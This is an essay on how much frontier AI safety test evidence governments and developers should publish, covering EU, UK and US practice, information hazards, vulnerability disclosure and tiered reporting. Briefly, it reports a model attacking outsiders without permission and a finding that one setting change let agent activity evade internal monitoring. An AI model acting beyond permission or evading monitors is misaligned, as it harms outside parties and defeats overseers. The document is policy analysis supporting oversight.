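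In Europe, the full Model Report goes to the AI Office and is not published. Under the Code of Practice, signatories publish a summary with a general description of the test results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one they have already assessed. The developer makes these judgements first, so a missing summary could mean that the Code did not require one or that the developer interpreted the Code in its own favour.

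Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and the outside experts they hire to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the progress of investigations. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if the two have an agreement that protects it well enough. A separate EU law lets anyone ask the Commission for a document, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

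### UK AISI's selected results

UK AISI has no legal duty to publish its test results. In a 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations, it said it would publish a selection, leave out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and keep the details of its methods confidential. Its first published results, in May 2024, referred to five models by colour names such as "Red" and "Green", so readers could not tell which company made each one. It now usually names the models.

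The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. Its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of results, so a developer or minister with access to the findings could have seen a trend long before the public did. AISI also publishes material that helps others run tests, such as optstop, a free tool that, according to the institute, continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

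It is unclear whether a developer can block publication, because the institute does not appear to have published a rule on consent or its detailed testing agreements. It did publish the finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders without permission, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. It also published a report on its own failed test in July. Developers therefore don't seem able to veto every criticism, but the institute has a reason to choose its words carefully because it depends on their goodwill for access to the next model.

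The institute is part of a government department, so it is subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The Act has exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and national security. It also has an absolute exemption for anything that comes from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. Several of these exemptions would probably apply to an unpublished test report.

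### CAISI's reports before and after June 2026

In June 2026, the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. The White House gave no public reason. A spokeswoman said only that many agencies were working on the president's AI agenda. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

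The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking why in August. But NIST, CAISI's parent body, listed several newer publications on its website in late November.

| Date | Publication or event | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute | United States |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | China |
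| Spring 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with UK AISI | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | Item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | China |
| Autumn 2026 | Guidance on preparing for incidents in training and testing | |

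The halt therefore either ended early for Chinese models or never applied to them. It can't have expired with the order's 60-day deadline on 1 August, because the GLM-5.2 assessment came out two weeks earlier. The Associated Press's description fits American models much better. But NIST lists no full assessment of a named American model since the joint reports of late 2024, so the centre had stopped publishing those about 18 months before the halt.

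CAISI's assessments of Chinese models show how much it can publish when it is allowed to. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI put Chinese and American models on one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, enough to raise a 50% success rate to about 91%.

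The reports also contain some information about American models, because CAISI uses them for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed that model about eight months behind the frontier, which CAISI could calculate only by testing the leading models too. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

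Part of the pattern may arise because CAISI does not need a Chinese developer's consent to test public weights and has no testing agreement to protect. Politics may also contribute, since a report that a Chinese model trails its American rivals suits the administration. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out quickly. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and the assessment describes the release of its weights, due by 27 July, as still to come.

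The government had withdrawn one document before the halt. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models before release. By 11 May the announcement page was gone, and the link later redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House explained the removal to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal's sources later said that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished the executive order.

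The agreements' main terms were still public after the page was removed. In June, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described them as joint research and tests before and after release. The deletion mainly took away an official text to cite when asking whether the government was keeping to it.

### The unpublished framework

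The executive order also called for a framework for how developers and the government would handle early access to models. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

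The White House won't publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models, but some companies have seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before officials went through the text on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

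Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the federal Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without outside oversight. The group asked the court to order the unclassified records released by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

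The two sides reached an agreement in September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The court filing of 15 September mainly narrowed the request to four kinds of record, though some accounts call the agreement a settlement. It is not clear that the government ever promised to release those records.

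The government refused on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberations or legal advice |
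| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The national-security ground applies only to information that the government has properly classified. In August, an official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. The government can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions, so both statements may have been true when officials made them. A judge will probably still want to know what changed, especially since officials had discussed the text in a meeting with many companies.

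The 2015 cybersecurity law protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. That protection does not obviously cover a framework that the government wrote itself. The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from the companies' confidential customer lists. Drafts and legal advice are routinely exempt from disclosure, but the draft order was the only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority, so the public has learned nothing new about that authority.

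The index alone shows that officials were approving early customers before they had written the rules for doing so. The first message it lists about trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos 5, and more than a month before the framework was finished.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. A judge can read the records in private and order the government to release any part that is not exempt. Tech Policy Press points out that the executive order does not require an unclassified summary for legislators, so Congress will not automatically receive one.

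### What one system card reveals about government tests

According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This shows that Anthropic was willing to publish some of UK AISI's findings.

Readers of the card can't check whether its list is complete, because UK AISI's full report is not public. They also can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or the card omits its findings.

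The gap is more serious because the government used CAISI's work to defend the June restrictions, and Anthropic used it to defend the product. If CAISI had published a short summary of the versions it tested, the number of attempts and the results, readers could have judged how far each claim was true without learning any technique.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is easier to check because UK AISI published its own result on attacks the model made without being asked. Readers could compare that result with the card and see that the two measured different situations. But UK AISI published it 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the first customers had only OpenAI's account.

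## Arguments over how much risk evidence should be public

Nearly everyone in the debate over disclosure wants to publish some evidence and withhold the rest. People who want CAISI to publish its results again would still keep secret a working attack on hospital software, and officials who defend secrecy still issue public warnings. The two sides disagree about whether to publish details such as scores, test conditions, thresholds and the names of companies.

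### Details that help attackers

The best-known case for caution comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of his categories matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In AI testing, this could be the exact prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.
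- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just from the news that something is possible. A report that a model can take over a company's network might encourage others to build one that can.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. If a government lists the five attacks that worry it most, it saves criminals the work of choosing.

Removing the technical details deals with data hazards but does little about the other two kinds of hazard. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* raises a similar concern that criminals could use hacking tests to improve their own systems.

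*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives the main reply. It argues that developers can safely publish general information about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown, but should warn the people who can fix specific weaknesses before disclosing them. Bostrom himself warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He doesn't try to weigh the harms he lists against the benefits of openness.

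The argument for keeping prompts and attack code secret is very strong. The argument for keeping scores secret is much weaker, because once a model is on sale, a criminal can find out how well it hacks by trying it. An unreleased model's score is more sensitive, because a foreign spy agency could use it to work out which company's weights are worth stealing.

### Tests that developers can prepare for

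A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on them, and the score will then overstate or understate what the model can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with inspections. A company that knows when outside evaluators are coming has time to tidy its documents and influence how staff behave. The paper discusses unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors already use, as one option.

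A company may design its product to cheat on a published test, as Volkswagen did. The official emissions test for cars followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Although the published test had made the cheating easier, the researchers could show that something was wrong because the legal limit was also public.

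This suggests that a government should hide the test questions but publish the limit. A developer that knows the limit may deliberately keep its model below it, which is good as long as the model's real ability, and not just its measured score, stays below the limit. Testers can check this with questions the developer has never seen.

The classified American threshold is a harder case because a small developer would learn almost nothing from a figure such as "60% of tasks" without a description of the tasks. The government would also have to publish a few sample tasks, and it could use old ones it no longer needs.

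### Candour and trade secrets

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, because a company that doesn't look for a danger has no finding to publish. They add that a company that discloses its results takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors can avoid by staying silent. This is probably the best argument for confidentiality in Britain and the United States, where the institutes depend on developers' cooperation.

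Requiring a minimum set of tests would keep companies from avoiding bad news by not testing. Some evidence also suggests that companies will keep cooperating with evaluators who publish their findings. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR non-public information for a report that METR could publish without their approval. In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking its systems for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring missed it completely. Anthropic later promised evaluators ongoing access. But these companies had volunteered, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would respond, or how any company would respond to a much worse finding.

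Developers also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. If a report gives too much detail, a competitor could copy a training method that a company spent a great deal to develop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes letting developers remove commercially sensitive, legally privileged and security-related material, as well as other companies' secrets, but not letting them remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

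*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* replies that publishing what competitors already know does a developer very little harm, and that the developer can share the rest privately with a government able to keep it secure. A success rate on a hacking test reveals almost nothing about how a company trained the model. But a bad result is also commercially sensitive, because it can drive customers away. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let the evaluator decide the final text and state whether the missing material affects the report's conclusions.

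### What outsiders can do with the evidence

Publication lets other people find mistakes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which created the set, then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The difference may be innocent, since OpenAI probably used more computing power and a different version of the model. But outsiders could ask about it only because OpenAI had published the score and the name of the test.

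Independent assessors could catch some technical errors in a secret test without making it public, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wants outside research centres to check the American cyber review. But the assessors would probably include few people who doubt that the review should exist.

Defenders also need evidence. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew, but the company later loosened them so that partners could share what they found. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this kind of change because the programme excluded most of them. A government can warn a large bank privately, but a public warning is the only practical way to reach every dental practice and town council.

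Voters and courts need evidence to judge whether a regulator is doing its job. The Next Web describes the American review as a barrier that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would label models, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which seems a sensible way to protect real secrets without hiding the whole process. Judges can also read secret records in private, and congressional committees can hold closed meetings, but someone outside the government must first know enough to bring a case or ask a question.

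*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the tobacco industry to show what can happen when only the seller has the evidence. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they funded public statements that stressed doubt about the harm. The report does not accuse AI companies of doing this, and many of them publish far more about their products' dangers than tobacco companies did.

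Small developers complain that they can't follow rules they haven't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials explained the framework. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the criteria for deciding which models the framework covers. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

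Critics with very different views on regulation object to this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, says a rulebook that only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". There is a good case for publishing the procedure, since explaining who decides, by when, and how to appeal would not help a hacker.

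Public findings put pressure on companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better safety practices because everyone can see which ones haven't. Whether this works depends on who chooses the measurements. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that doctors and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, whose health outcomes then got worse. If AI developers choose their own tests, they could similarly avoid the ones most likely to make them look bad.

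### Reports that alarm, mislead or advertise

Evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful, and customers pay for powerful models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing fears of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. It may have been sincere, but the announcement made the model famous. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

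Reports can also alarm people needlessly. A headline that AI can break into any company would badly misrepresent a test on a practice network that nobody was defending. Reports can just as easily give false reassurance. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company announces only that a review took place, readers may assume the result was good. The phrase "tested by the government" in a sales brochure would be true but could still mislead customers.

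Bostrom notes that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to provide more information. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts behind each result, the conditions of the test and its main weaknesses. Testers should also decide in advance what they will publish, because a company that announces only impressive results is advertising, even if every figure is correct. Newspapers may still leave out the caveats.

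### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies often took years to fix them, so some researchers began publishing the full details immediately. This forced companies to act but also helped criminals. Most of the industry now uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details.

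Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the fix so that users have time to install it (Willis, 2021). Since July 2025, the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, when it reported the flaw and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). This lets users know that a problem exists without revealing to attackers what it is.

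A fixed deadline can make a flaw public before the fix is available. In January 2015 Google published details of a Windows flaw after 90 days, two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google later added a short grace period for fixes that are almost ready, but it kept the deadline because a company that can always get more time has less reason to hurry.

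AI is now straining this system. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May 2026, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November the total was 5,087, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

Under a 90-day rule, the deadline for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May would have passed by 20 August. Only 629 fixes were known in November, so at least 967 of those flaws still had no known fix. If Anthropic published them all on time, it would give attackers hundreds of unrepaired flaws to exploit, but if it waited, maintainers would learn that it did not enforce the deadline. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, had already complained in the first weeks of the programme's public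 dashboard that ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished.

Coordinated disclosure works well for a specific weakness in the safeguards of a closed model, because one company can repair it for everyone. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so 90 days would often be far too generous. But other AI findings fit this system badly:

- A dangerous capability has no patch. If a model is very good at hacking, the people who must make repairs are the owners of every network it could attack, and no deadline can apply to all of them.
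- One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. The tester would have to warn competitors at the same time, and any of them could leak the method.
- Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011 two teams of virologists, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams wrote papers listing the mutations involved.

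The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before asked for such a restriction. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

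Supporters of the restriction argued that a terrorist or a careless laboratory could start a pandemic using the methods. Kawaoka and others replied that health officials needed the list of mutations to check birds for them and get an early warning.

The compromise was to give the missing details only to scientists with a good reason to see them. The editor of *Science* said his journal's decision would depend heavily on a clear government plan for doing this. No workable plan appeared, and experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. They recommended full publication after a delay.

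In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers, which clarified, among other things, that ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper. Members split 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's, even though they had all received the same confidential briefings. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

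The H5N1 precedent is useful for biological tests of AI models, where a transcript might contain a laboratory method that stays dangerous for decades. It is a poor guide to most hacking results, because a hacking score is useful even without the attack code, whereas the mutations were both the useful and the dangerous part of the H5N1 research. Hacking results also go out of date much faster.

The motives also differed. The virologists wanted to publish and the government wanted to stop them, but an AI developer may be as keen as the government to keep a bad result quiet. AI also has no equivalent of the advisory board, which was outside the research teams and explained its recommendations in public.

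### Different details for different readers

Tiered disclosure gives each group the information it can use and protect. In one of the more detailed versions, proposed by Kolt and colleagues, only governments would receive information about how a company trains its models and what it plans to build. Information about test results, incidents and safety measures would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, so that they could not benefit from others' reports while hiding their results.

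One proposal is to check that a government body can protect evidence of risk, understand it, act on it and make impartial decisions. Within a government, a report on hacking might go only to the cybersecurity agency. Versions for competitors could leave out the company's name, although readers could often guess it.

The proposal has no tier for the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by contrast, argues that policy should often put public disclosure first because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm. It would send information elsewhere only for a specific reason, such as an unfixed weakness.

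Work from 2026 concentrates on outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to them. More detail about a developer's own tests helps evaluators check its safety claims, but it also increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure to the public:

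- nothing at all
- a statement that a review took place
- a summary of the findings
- a detailed report with the evidence and methods

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. As a compromise for reluctant developers, they also discuss an exit clause that would let a company keep the findings private, but not the fact that the review happened. This might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then learn least about the reviews with the worst findings.

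Developers' promises are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, recognisably Google DeepMind's, in which the company "aims" to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk. The framework lets the company decide what to tell them and contains no promise to publish evaluation reports.

Tiers also have a drawback. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status, so people with access tend to overestimate the danger of publishing. A tiered system therefore needs set dates when information automatically moves to a wider group unless someone gives a reason to stop it. The H5N1 dispute showed that the system also has to exist before the first difficult case.

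### One hacking result in six parts

Suppose that on 1 March government testers find that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, takes over a practice company network in 7 of 20 runs. In one run it uses a previously unknown flaw in a common file-sharing program. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April.

| Part of the finding | Who needs it | What harm publication adds | When the harm fades |
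|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model can take over a small network | Anyone who runs a network, customers, legislators | May encourage imitators, or thieves who want the weights | Mostly at release; the rest when downloadable models catch up, perhaps half a year later |
| Success rate: 7 of 20 | Other testers, security planners, journalists | Very little beyond the conclusion | Almost at once |
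| Model version and access: pre-release, safeguards off | Other testers, courts, customers | May reveal an unannounced product | At release |
| Task description | Other testers, the developer, defenders | Lets developers train for the test; may show which targets worry the government | When testers stop using the task; later if it contains secret intelligence |
| Transcripts | The developer, a few independent assessors | Shows an attack step by step | Partly when the flaws are fixed; general techniques stay useful for longer |
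| Exploit: code that uses the unknown flaw | The maker of the program | Gives criminals a working attack | When most users have installed the fix; never on systems that nobody updates |

Readers need more than the conclusion to judge the risk. Saying that the model "can" carry out an attack would be true whether it succeeded in 1 of 100 runs or 99. With 7 successes in 20, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 59%, so the model is clearly a threat but does not attack reliably. The version and access tested also matter, because customers will get the model with its safeguards on. The conclusion, the success count, and the version and access tested could all be published on 1 April, when customers have to decide whether to use the model.

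The testers should send the exploit to the program's maker on 1 March. If the maker releases a fix on 15 April, the testers could publish the technical details on 15 May under Project Zero's rules. The AI developer and independent assessors should get the transcripts immediately, and the public could later get a version without the attack steps. The testers could publish a general description of the task with the results, and the full task once they have replaced it.

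If the 20 runs had tested advice on making a pathogen, the first three parts could still be public. The transcripts would be much more dangerous, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be patched like a software flaw. An expert would have to decide whether the public could ever see them, and might decide against it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about what happens after publication, so evidence could settle them. The best data come from ordinary software. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had lasted about ten months on average, and after disclosure the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given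 moment. Publishing a flaw therefore helps attackers but also gets the flaw fixed sooner. Neither study shows what happens when testers publish a model's success rate without the method.

Similar evidence for AI would not be hard to collect. Developers could check their logs to see how often people try a jailbreak after it is published, and how soon. Testers could give a model public and hidden versions of the same questions, and a large gap between the scores would suggest that the developer had trained for the public ones. Researchers could test whether publication makes companies less open by comparing how many outside tests each developer allowed before and after a disclosure law took effect. The halt to CAISI's reports might have shown whether secrecy makes companies share more, but outsiders can't see what the companies shared.

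Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If publishing a task description raised the chance of a serious attack by one in 10,000 but helped thousands of organisations improve their defences, some people might accept the risk, while others would refuse any avoidable increase in the chance of a disaster. An American official may value a month's head start for American defenders more than an equal warning for everyone, while managers at a British hospital would reasonably want to be warned at the same time.

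People also differ on whether the public has a right to know about a danger it can do nothing about. Someone who believes in that right would want the conclusion published even if it changed no one's behaviour. A related reason for openness, given by Bostrom, is that norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception makes the next one easier. People who trust the officials in charge will worry less about this. But that trust depends partly on the officials' record, which the public can judge only if enough of it is published.
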